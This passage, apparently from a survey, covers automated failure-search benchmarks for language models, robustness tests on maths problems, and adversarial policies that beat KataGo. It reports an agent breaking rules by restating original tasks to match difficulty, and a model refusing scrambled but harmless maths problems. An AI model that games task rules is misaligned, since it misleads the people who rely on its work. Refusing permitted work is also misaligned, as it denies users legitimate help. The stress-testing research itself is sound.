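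There is better evidence that ProbeLLM's search finds more kinds of failure than static benchmarks do. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 240 failures from existing benchmarks fell into 4 groups, while about 240 from ProbeLLM fell into 19. The groups also seem coherent. When reviewers saw four failures from one group and one from another, they picked out the odd one 93% of the time. But many failures belonged to no group, from 32% for Grok-4.1-fast to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These may be isolated mistakes, or they may be part of patterns that 500 questions were too few to reveal.

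### Why difficulty alone is a poor goal

A program that maximised difficulty alone would do best with questions that nobody can answer, including those with wrong answer keys. AutoBencher therefore combines three measures. If v is the list of all the models' accuracies on a topic, they are

Difficulty = 1 − max(v)

Separation = mean of |v − mean(v)|

Novelty = 1 − rank correlation between v and v̂

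where v̂ is the list of accuracies predicted from the same models' results on existing benchmarks. The program looks for the topic with the highest value of

J = Novelty + β₁ × Difficulty + β₂ × Separation

among topics important enough to matter, for example those whose Wikipedia pages get enough views.

The choice of topic depends heavily on the weights β₁ and β₂. Suppose three models all score 5% on one topic, and score 70%, 50% and 30% on another. The first topic has a difficulty of 0.95 and a separation of 0, and the second has a difficulty of 0.30 and a separation of 0.13. Ignoring novelty, the second topic scores higher only if separation has at least about five times the weight of difficulty. A small set of questions can also score high on novelty by luck, if it happens to rank the models in a surprising order.

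AutoBencher produced about 4,000 questions in six areas. The best model's accuracy was 22% lower than on benchmarks written by people, and the correlation between model rankings was 27% lower. AutoBencher was designed to find questions with these effects, so the specific findings are more informative. For example, Gemini Pro, one of the strongest models on existing history benchmarks, did worse than the much smaller Mistral-7B on questions about the Permian extinction and about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford.

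Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, measured what happens when a search has no reason to vary its questions. They used reinforcement learning to train a questioner against vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The reward for a question was

R = λ₁(d₁ + d₂) × V × (1 − C) − λ₂(1 − V)

V is 1 if the question is valid and C is 1 if the target answers correctly, so only a valid question that the target answers incorrectly receives a reward. An invalid question receives a penalty of λ₂. d₁ is larger when the question differs in meaning from earlier ones that the target failed on the same image, and d₂ shrinks as more questions begin with the same two words.

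With the full reward, the target failed 47.6% of valid questions. With d₁ and d₂ removed from the reward, the target failed 66.7%, but the questioner had settled on a few templates, such as questions beginning "How many", and covered 108 distinct skills instead of 126. The narrower search would look better if judged by failure rate alone.

Aiming for a middle level of difficulty also helps avoid false failures, because a task that some model has solved is less likely to be broken. In *AutoDataBench*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to training data. They gave AI agents a task and records of DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempting it, and asked for a new task that would test the same behaviour. The new task counted only if DeepSeek solved it in one to four of six attempts. Only 15% to 25% of tasks met this condition when the agents had 45 minutes. With three hours, the best agent's overall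 score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, mainly because it had time to test drafts on DeepSeek and adjust them.

### Three other ways to produce the questions

Jain and colleagues trained a questioner by updating its parameters based on the target's answers, whereas GPT-5.2 in ProbeLLM stays the same. They used 1,000 photographs and the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL-3B as both questioner and target. Before training, the target answered 32.2% of the questioner's valid questions incorrectly. This rate was 39.9% with ConMe, the best method without reinforcement learning, which writes follow-up questions after seeing the target's first responses. Reinforcement learning reached 47.6%, or 50.7% if the questioner first studied questions from existing collections of known failures. The questions grew more complex during training, from counting objects to picking one out by its texture or position.

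*STRESSEVAL* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method of the same name that begins by diagnosing a model's errors. GPT-5.2 answered 4,100 questions based on text passages, tables and knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts), and got 449 wrong. For each error, GPT-5.2 then wrote a "difficulty card" recording the step that went wrong and the feature of the question that caused it. In one example, a table lists one price per month and another per year, and the model compares them without converting.

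If the error came from poor reasoning, the program invents a new source with fictional names and sets the same trap in it, so that the target can't rely on remembered facts. If the target lacked a fact, the program keeps the original source and writes new questions that depend on that fact. The 449 errors led to 1,929 new questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of ten models, at 46.4%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 37.4%. GPT-5.2 itself scored 34.3%.

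Liu, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *ARENABENCHER*, revised existing questions using feedback from several models, so that the new tests would not be tailored to the weaknesses of only one. For each question, GPT-4o describes the skill being tested and writes five new versions, which are tried on three models drawn from a pool of six. This is done over three rounds, and the versions on which the models do worst on average are used as examples in the next round. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the best model, an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, fell from 90.1% to 58.6%. With feedback from only one model, it fell to 63.7%.

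Liu and colleagues also report that their method makes tests fairer and separates models better, but by their definitions it cannot do both. Separation is the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean. Fairness is 100% minus the average distance of the models' failure rates from their mean. The two distances are equal, so separation and fairness always add up to 100%. With feedback from three models, separation fell on all three benchmarks, for example from 15.2 to 12.2 points on GSM8K.

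### Who checks the answer key?

In most of these systems, the model that writes the questions also checks them.

| System | Question writer | Checker | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbeLLM | GPT-5.2 with web search and Python | GPT-5.2 | 93.6% of reference answers correct |
| StressEval | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 98.5% of questions answerable, 99.7% unambiguous |
| ArenaBencher | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 96 of 100 questions correct |
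| Trained questioner | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL in training, Gemini 3 Flash for the results | Reviewers agreed with Gemini on 80% of validity judgements and 75% of failures |

A model that overlooks a flaw while writing a question may well overlook it again while checking. In ArenaBencher, GPT-4o approved a question about speed and distance that could not be solved because it didn't state the time. ProbeLLM is partly protected because it uses evidence from outside the model, such as web pages and program output, but GPT-5.2 still decides what to look up and how to interpret it. Only the vision-language study used a final checker from a different company, and reviewers disagreed with that checker on a quarter of the failures. This disagreement is large relative to the study's main result, a gap of eight percentage points.

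AutoDataBench more fully separates the model that checks tasks from the agents that write them. Claude Opus 5 checks each task for eight disqualifying defects, such as a grader that never tests the result, and none of the agents writing the tasks is a Claude model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the most tasks at the right difficulty, 12 of 48, but only 5 passed the check. The check caught it restating original tasks, which is the easiest way to match their difficulty but is against the rules.

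StressEval's filter for bad questions seems to help, even though it uses the same model that writes the questions. When Chen and colleagues removed the filter, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy fell from 50.3% to 39.2% on tables and from 14.8% to 11.7% on text. The share of answerable questions also fell, from 98.4% to 92.0%, so some of the added difficulty came from unanswerable questions. On knowledge graphs, however, accuracy rose from 33.2% to 43.1%.

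The human reviews are reassuring about the questions as a whole but less so about the failures, because wrong reference answers are more common among them, as the calculation in the previous section showed. If 6.4% of ProbeLLM's reference answers are wrong and each one counts as a failure, they make up 7% of the failures of a model with an 86% error rate and 18% of the failures of a model with a 36% error rate.

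For StressEval's 900 questions about missing facts, "answerable" meant only that the question required a fact absent from the source, so this part of the review did not confirm the answers. Each missing fact comes from the original benchmark's answer key, and the program uses only cases where GPT-5.2 disagreed with that key. In the text category, 78 such disagreements produced 468 questions, so one wrong answer in the key would affect six new questions on average.

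Weaker models may also write questions that only seem harder. When Huang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 as the writer, four target models failed an average of 55% of the questions from Llama-3.3-70B and 40% of those from the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.2 failed 46% of Llama's questions and 32% of Claude's. The researchers take this as a sign that ProbeLLM works with different writers, but more wrong answer keys from Llama would also raise the measured error rates. In StressEval, the lightweight Llama 4 Scout similarly wrote some of the hardest questions.

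### Comparing models

A checked failure shows that the target can make a particular mistake, and a group of similar failures gives developers something to investigate. The error rates are harder to use because ProbeLLM runs a separate search for each model. Llama-3.1-8B's 86% error rate on MMLU and DeepSeek-V3.2's 36% therefore come from different questions. A gap this large probably reflects a real difference in ability, but smaller ones may not. GPT-4o-mini had error rates of 76% and 65% in two of the paper's experiments on questions grown from MBPP. With 100 questions in each search, chance alone could produce that difference.

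A comparison is fairer when every model gets the same questions, preferably ones that none of them helped select. Lu and colleagues tested Llama3-8B on all 1,330 tasks from the GPT-4o search, unchanged, but GPT-4o had chosen those tasks while testing itself. StressEval also gives every model the same questions, but they are all derived from GPT-5.2's errors. That may be why GPT-5.2 scored only 10.0% on knowledge-graph questions with missing facts, while the older Qwen2.5-72B scored 33.9%. Which model writes the questions also matters, as Gemini 3 did particularly well on those written by Gemini 2.5.

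None of these figures estimates how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the programs are designed to find failures and do not record the probabilities needed to correct for this bias.

### Do the failures last?

Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM on successive models from two companies, using starting questions from four of the benchmarks.

| Model | Release | Average error rate | Groups of failures |
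|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | March 2023 | 75% | 16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 63% | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 36% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 29% | 5 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | September 2023 | 81% | 16 |
| Ministral-8B | October 2024 | 74% | 19 |
| Ministral-3-8B | December 2025 | 57% | 16 |

The newer models fail less often, and some of GPT-5.2's remaining failures are in very specialised areas, such as a topic in electron spectroscopy. The number of groups fell for OpenAI's models but not for Mistral's. This number partly depends on how many failures the program has to group.

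Each model again had its own search, so the table can't show whether GPT-5.2 still fails the questions GPT-3.5 got wrong. But Huang and colleagues found similar failures across generations, which suggests that some weaknesses persist. A direct test would give both models the questions GPT-3.5 got wrong several times, since even GPT-3.5 would get some of them right on a second try.

Training on the failures can reduce them. Huang and colleagues trained two models on a mix of questions the models had previously answered correctly and incorrectly. Accuracy on a set of error-prone questions improved, with the largest gains at about 150 to 200 training examples, and performance on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. But the error-prone questions came from the earlier searches, and a new search against the updated models might have found other failures just as easily.

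In the vision-language study, Jain and colleagues trained a questioner against each of three models, Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. Some weaknesses persisted, with the smallest model failing 57.5% of questions about recognising signs and the newest failing 49.9%. Others seemed to disappear, with failures at spotting fine differences falling from 58.2% to 12.2%. Questions about user interfaces, such as menus and buttons on a screen, also seemed much easier for the newest model, which failed 23.5% of them, compared with 56.6% for the smallest. But when the researchers replaced the 3-billion-parameter questioner with a 7-billion-parameter one, the newest model's failure rate on user interfaces rose to 50.0%.

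## Known maths problems with changed names, numbers and wording

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) randomly changed known school maths problems without looking at any model's answers. Their results therefore estimate average-case performance on the altered problems, not the worst case. A program that searches for failures will find some in almost any model, so its results don't show how much of a model's skill survives ordinary changes.

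### From a problem to a template

The researchers, most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates, with variables in place of the names and numbers. Each variable has a set of allowed values, and further conditions keep the answer sensible, for example by ensuring that divisions leave no remainder. A program fills in each template at random and calculates the new answer with the same formula. The researchers made 50 versions of each question and arranged the resulting 5,000 questions into 50 tests, each containing one version of every original.

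The table shows how this works with an invented problem. Its template computes (x + y)/k, where k must divide x + y.

| Change | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mara has 24 novels and 18 comics. She packs them all into boxes of 6. How many boxes does she fill? | 7 |
| Names | Tomas has 24 plates and 18 bowls. He packs them all into boxes of 6. How many boxes does he fill? | 7 |
| Names and numbers | Tomas has 57 plates and 39 bowls. He packs them all into boxes of 8. How many boxes does he fill? | 12 |
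| Added step | Mara has 24 novels and 18 comics. She gives away a third of the comics and packs the rest of her books into boxes of 6. How many boxes does she fill? | 6 |
| Irrelevant clause | Mara has 24 novels and 18 comics, though 6 of the comics are a little thinner than the others. She packs them all into boxes of 6. How many boxes does she fill? | 7 |

A model that subtracts the six thin comics would answer 6 to the last question.

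Mirzadeh and colleagues read ten random versions of each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. They tested 25 models and gave each one eight worked examples before every question. The next table gives accuracy in percent for seven of them, with the standard deviation across the 50 tests in brackets.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause |
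|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 (3.5) | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 (3.6) | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 (2.9) | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87.0 | 79.1 (3.0) | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 (3.4) | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 (1.9) | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 (1.8) | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores on the 50 tests were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 points apart. When only the names changed, scores varied less and stayed closer to the score on the original problems.

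Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching each question to solution steps seen in training and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning. Critics have answered that much of the drop in scores was within sampling error, that the new questions were harder, and that the strongest models' scores fell only slightly.

### Chance variation

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov object in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that luck alone could explain the spread in Gemma 2 9B's scores on the variants. The model averaged 79.1%. If it had that chance of answering each question correctly, its score on 100 questions would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The observed standard deviation was only 3.0 points.

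Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that luck should play no part. Someone who understands a school problem solves it whatever the names are, so the score should hardly vary at all. The published figures allow a rough check of both positions. If pₜ is the chance of solving a random version of template t, the variance of the number of correct answers is

Σ pₜ(1 − pₜ)

summed over the 100 templates. For Gemma 2 9B this was about 9, the square of 3.0. It would be 0 if the model always solved or always failed a given template, and 16.5 if every template were equally chancy. Gemma 2 9B must therefore have solved some versions of many problems and failed others. That is real inconsistency, although arithmetic slips would produce it as well as faulty reasoning.

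Sampling error also affects the drop from the original questions to the variants. With only 100 originals, a score of 88% has a 95% confidence interval from about 80% to 93%, which includes Phi-3.5-mini's 82.1% on the variants. Ivanova and colleagues found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Three did significantly worse on the variants, and one, the base version of Llama 3 8B, did better. Two of these four results are doubtful. The published table gives the base versions of Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B the same variant scores as their instruction-tuned versions, despite very different scores on the originals, which looks like a copying error.

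A real drop in accuracy can still give a non-significant result. The experiment was too small to confirm a six-point loss, and Ivanova and colleagues' test ignored that each variant shares a template with an original question. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models with a statistical method that accounts for the shared templates, and found a significant effect in 8. Sampling variation could therefore explain many of the individual drops, but not all of them.

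### Larger numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to keep the new numbers close to the old ones, but in the template their paper uses as its illustration, the total number of toys ranges from 100 to 500, while the original question had 62. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two of the models added numbers of different lengths correctly, then estimated how often each would get all three sums in this problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the published ranges and 86.6% with smaller ones. This difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's actual loss of 5.9 points on the variants. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had shown no loss on the variants, the difference was 0.8 points. Both estimates closely match the models' results, but they are based on a single template.

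Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked the arithmetic differently, by extracting the equations from Gemma 2 9B's answers. The model got 98.9% of them right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. Over a four-step solution, that difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points, but accuracy fell by 8. Arithmetic errors seem to explain most of the drop for some models and only a small part for others.

The larger study also had mixed results. Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, and when they controlled for this, the drop in performance was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Phi-2's drop was no longer significant when the model wrote Python code and the computer did the arithmetic. The researchers found a better explanation than patterns learned from training data for every model except Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B.

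### Stronger models and irrelevant clauses

The results for new names and numbers support the objection that stronger models lose less. GPT-4o lost 0.1 points, and o1-mini, another OpenAI model, gained 1.5. Adding two clauses that lengthen the calculation lowered Gemma 2 9B's score by another 37 points but did not lower o1-preview's. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw the steep fall in the smaller models as evidence against formal reasoning, but longer problems are harder for people too, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

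Every model did significantly worse when irrelevant clauses were added to the problems. GPT-4o lost 32 points and o1-preview lost 15. In one example, the question asked how many kiwis someone had picked over three days and mentioned that five of them were smaller than average. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five. Showing models eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause mostly didn't help.

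A model might subtract the small kiwis because it treats everything in a question as relevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this idea on GPT-4o and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, of which 945 were usable. On the full set, the drops in accuracy were similar to those found in 2024. GPT-5.5 then selected the 117 questions whose added clause, in its judgment, no reasonable reader could take as relevant. On these, the three models' accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

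This is good evidence that unclear questions caused much of the loss in the new set. It is weaker evidence about Apple's questions, some of which are hard to call ambiguous, since small kiwis still count as kiwis. Another weakness is that a language model did the filtering and may have removed the clauses most likely to mislead language models. When a second model judged the clauses, it kept 36% of them instead of 12%, and the losses were still indistinguishable from zero. With so few questions, though, the experiment could easily miss a loss of two or three points.

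### New tests built to match old ones

Templates keep the structure of the original problems. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI instead had people write an entirely new test, GSM1k, to match GSM8K. They kept its 1,205 problems private to prevent them from leaking into training data.

The researchers put much of their work into checking that the two tests were equally hard. They matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, also did about equally well on both tests.

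Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Scores fell consistently across the Phi and Mistral families, while the leading models' scores fell little or not at all. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which is consistent with memorisation, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One model with a large drop had shown little sign of having memorised the text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on very similar problems or picked the version of a model that did best on GSM8K.

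Even the affected models had real skill. Phi-2 lost 6 points on GSM1k but still solved over half of the new problems. It lost 11.6 points on Apple's variants, nearly twice as much. The extra loss fits the finding that Phi-2 struggles with larger numbers, since only GSM1k matched the original answers in size. The comparison is rough, though, because the variants come from only 100 original questions.

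An earlier study of image recognition found a more regular pattern. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that classifiers sort into 1,000 categories, and researchers had tuned their models against the same test images for years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original collection process to make a new test of 10,000 images, known as ImageNetV2. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older one, from 56.5% to 44.0%. Yet the ranking hardly changed, and the scores lay close to a straight line:

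new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

The researchers divided the drop into three parts. Written in terms of accuracy, with A for average-case performance on the kind of image each test samples, the division is

old score − new score = (old score − A_old) + (A_old − A_new) + (A_new − new score)

The gap between the old score and A_old grows when models overfit to the images in the old test. A_old − A_new measures how much harder the new kind of image is. The remaining gap is sampling error, which is at most about one point with 10,000 images.

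Each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. If fitting to the old test had caused the drop, later models, which had been through more rounds of tuning, should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, though they noted that this check would not detect fitting that caused the same drop in every model.

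They could also change the drop by choosing different images. For each photograph, they recorded the share of workers who agreed that it showed the category. When agreement averaged 73%, close to that of the original test, accuracy fell by 11.8 points. At 85% it fell by only 3.2 points, and at 93% it rose by 2.1. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found that matching the agreement to that of the original test had introduced a bias. After they measured agreement again and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 points of the initial 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

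### Memorised items, harder items and fragile skill

Memorising test items raises a model's score only on the old test, so its score drops on new problems of equal difficulty. The size of the drop depends on the model's training data, as with GSM1k. Harder items lower scores even for models that were not trained on the old test, but they tend to leave the ranking of models unchanged, as with ImageNetV2.

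A model with fragile skill solves one version of a problem and fails another that is no harder. A new test alone can't reveal this, because the weakness would lower the score on the old test too. Detecting it requires several versions of the same problem, preferably a problem that nobody has published.

GSM-Symbolic mixes the three causes, since its original questions were public, its new numbers are larger and it tests many versions of each problem. Comparing changed names with changed numbers doesn't fully separate them. A model that had memorised the answer "7" would still be right after Mara became Tomas, and wrong after 24 became 57. But a model that was bad at arithmetic would also make mistakes with the larger numbers.

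### Newer models in mathematics

Later tests suggest that changing the names and numbers in school maths problems now lowers accuracy only slightly. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on 1,000 pairs of original and changed problems from GSM-Symbolic. When the model reasoned in words, its accuracy was 1.3 percentage points lower on the changed problems, and 1.8% of the problems went from right to wrong. Letting it write code did not make it more robust.

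*VAR-MATH* (2025) replaced the numbers in competition problems with new values, and the loss of accuracy varied widely between models. On problems from a 2023 American contest, accuracy averaged over the versions fell by 38.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but by only 2.6% for Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a model of the same size. This gap suggests that the Qwen model had memorised many of the original problems. The study also used a stricter score, which counts a problem as solved only if the model answers every version correctly. This lowers results even for a fairly reliable model. A model with a 90% chance on each of five versions would get all five right only 59% of the time.

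*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports results on 400 Olympiad problems that experts and language models had altered. Every model tested on both versions did worse on the altered problems. The drop can't be attributed to memorisation alone, because some changes made the problems harder. In one case, the original task was to find all possible values of a number k, and the new task was to find the even numbers for which an equation has an even number of solutions.

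*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambles the text of problems from the AIME, an American contest for strong school students, without changing the mathematics. It uses 13 reversible changes, such as spelling words backwards or writing the problem in a zigzag on a grid. For most of these changes, the prompt included instructions for undoing them. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, while two open models, Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B, lost about half of their accuracy or more.

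Simple word substitutions barely lowered any model's accuracy. The large losses came when the model had to reassemble the text letter by letter. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of one year's problems when the text zigzagged across the page and 65% when it zigzagged up and down. A drop like that mostly reflects how well the model can decode the text. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attack.

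### Medical questions without the answer choices

Models still lose a lot of accuracy on medical tests when the format changes. *From Small to Large*, the study mentioned earlier for its answer-key audit, also gave twelve models the same medical questions with and without the answer choices. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the choices to 50.9% without them.

Part of this is lost guessing. If a model knows a share K of the answers and guesses the rest among m options, its score is

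K + (1 − K)/m

With four options, a score of 82.3% corresponds to a K of about 76%, so guessing accounts for roughly 6 of the 31 points. The other 25 may reflect stricter grading of free answers, as well as options helping the model recall the right answer or rule out wrong ones. *Green Shielding* (2026) found a similar loss of 22.2% on one medical test but only 3.9% on another. Making the question sound anxious, or rewriting it in the first person, had smaller effects.

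Adding wrong options also lowers scores, but guessing explains more of this loss. In *CLEAR* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.3% on medical exam questions with one wrong option and 56.8% with four. By the same formula, K falls only from 55% to 46%, so more than half of the drop comes from fewer correct guesses.

### From the average change to the worst one

All of these figures average over changes that nobody chose for their effect. A stricter approach is to use the worst result from several changes. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition on predicting which problems a model will still solve after they are changed, rewrites each maths problem in several ways, with new names, different wording, typing errors or distracting facts. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) defines the labels for problems that the model always solves in their original form. Such a problem is "spurious"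 if any one kind of change lowers accuracy by at least 25 points, and "robust" if no kind lowers it by more than 10.

The same model looks much less reliable when it is scored on the worst case, because different changes can make it fail on different problems. In the earlier example, ten attacks each fooled a system on a different tenth of its inputs.

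## Adversaries trained to beat the Go program KataGo

An opponent in a game can keep searching for whatever the target system handles worst, whereas the altered maths problems came from fixed kinds of changes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained such an opponent, called an adversary, against KataGo, then the strongest openly available Go program. KataGo plays far better than any person, but the adversary beat it in 97% of games. Most amateur players can beat the adversary.

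### Go, tree search and visits

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. Stones never move, but when a player fills a group's last liberty, the whole group is removed. A group with two separate enclosed spaces, called eyes, is normally safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Players score points for how much of the board they control, White gets a few extra points for moving second, and the player with the higher score wins.

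KataGo's neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The program then tries out promising moves and replies, which makes it stronger than the network alone. KataGo plays games against itself this way, and the network learns to predict the stronger play that results, as KataGo's developer, David Wu, explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*.

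The method for trying out moves is Monte Carlo tree search, which ProbeLLM adapted for choosing questions. In Go, it builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. On its own turns, the program follows the move c from position x with the highest value of

V(c) + α π(c) √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

Here V(c) is the average estimated value of the positions already searched after that move, π(c) is the network's probability for the move, and S counts the positions in that part of the tree. The constant α sets how much the program explores. If α is 1 and the tree holds 400 positions, a move with a network probability of 1% gets a bonus of about 0.2 before its first try, but only about 0.02 after nine tries. If those tries look bad, the search mostly goes elsewhere, so a good move that the network underrates can go unnoticed for a long time.

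Each trip down the search tree is called a visit, so at 4,096 visits KataGo extends its tree about 4,096 times before choosing a move. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2022 version, with no search, played at about the level of a top-100 European player. The December 2023 version needed about 64 visits to play better than any human. Ten million visits take over an hour per move, even on a fast home computer.

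People still need a head start against KataGo. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, as 권 reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (2026). He began each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move.

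### Training against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary by having it play against a copy of KataGo whose network was frozen. They used only the adversary's own moves as training data, because including KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. They assumed "grey-box" access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position and read the output, but could not use its weights.

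The adversary also uses tree search. KataGo's normal search assumes that the opponent's network is the same as its own, while the adversary's search queries KataGo's network for the probability of each reply and picks replies at random in those proportions. This predicts KataGo's moves well when KataGo plays without search, and less well when it searches. Simulating KataGo's full search at every reply would multiply the computation by KataGo's number of visits, and sampling from the network was enough. The adversary used 600 visits per move in the main tests.

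An untrained adversary would lose nearly every game against a strong opponent and learn slowly. The researchers therefore first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. Once the adversary could beat the latest version when KataGo played without search, they gradually raised KataGo's search to as many as 131,072 visits.

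The first adversary, trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner and left a few stones scattered through KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo then passed, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules in use, KataGo got no points for territory that still had enemy stones in it.

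The win looks like a technicality, since two human players would have agreed to remove the scattered stones before counting. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these rules and that they had switched off its settings for human-style play. They then blocked KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. A new adversary trained against that version found a much more serious weakness.

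### The cyclic attack

The new adversary first places a small group of stones in an area where KataGo is strong, which gets KataGo to surround the group with a closed loop of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the loop from outside and gradually fills its liberties. KataGo could save the loop by capturing the small group inside, which is usually easy because that group has few liberties and no way to defend itself. Instead, KataGo plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the loop.

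KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but only gradually. The adversary's win rate at ten million visits is imprecise because it comes from only 50 games, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 84%. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, equivalent to running one V100 graphics processor for 2,223 days. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and a later estimate of KataGo's training computation lowers the share to 10%.

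Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other programs stronger than any human. These rates are low, but the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than those of its actual opponent. Discussing the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers confirmed that the wins came from the same cyclic attack. He added that he was a weak amateur and could beat the adversary himself.

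People can carry out the attack without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, learned it from records of the adversary's games. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes him as an amateur player. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would be almost certain to beat anyone, and he beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other players have since repeated the attack against several more programs, including ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

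### Ratings and exploitability

Go players and programs usually get ratings on the Elo scale, which predicts the result of a game from the difference d between two ratings:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The Elo model is the Rasch model from item response theory on a different scale, with the opponent's rating in place of an item's difficulty. Under this model, the adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits would put it about 620 points above KataGo. Since KataGo at that setting beats the best humans, the adversary would also be far above every human. But amateurs beat the adversary, so no set of ratings can fit all three results.

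The networks on KataGo's training site get their ratings by playing other KataGo networks. If none of them uses the cyclic attack, the ratings will not reflect a weakness to it.

Exploitability measures worst-case performance in a game. It is the result that the best possible opponent would get against a program, minus the result under perfect play by both sides:

exploitability(π) = max u(π′, π) − v, over all opponents π′

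Here u(π′, π) is opponent π′'s average result against program π, and v is the result under perfect play. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players take each colour equally often, v is 0.5. The adversary won 97.3% of its games, so KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least about 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5.

A trained adversary gives only a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, because another opponent might exploit it more. Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can calculate the best opponent exactly.

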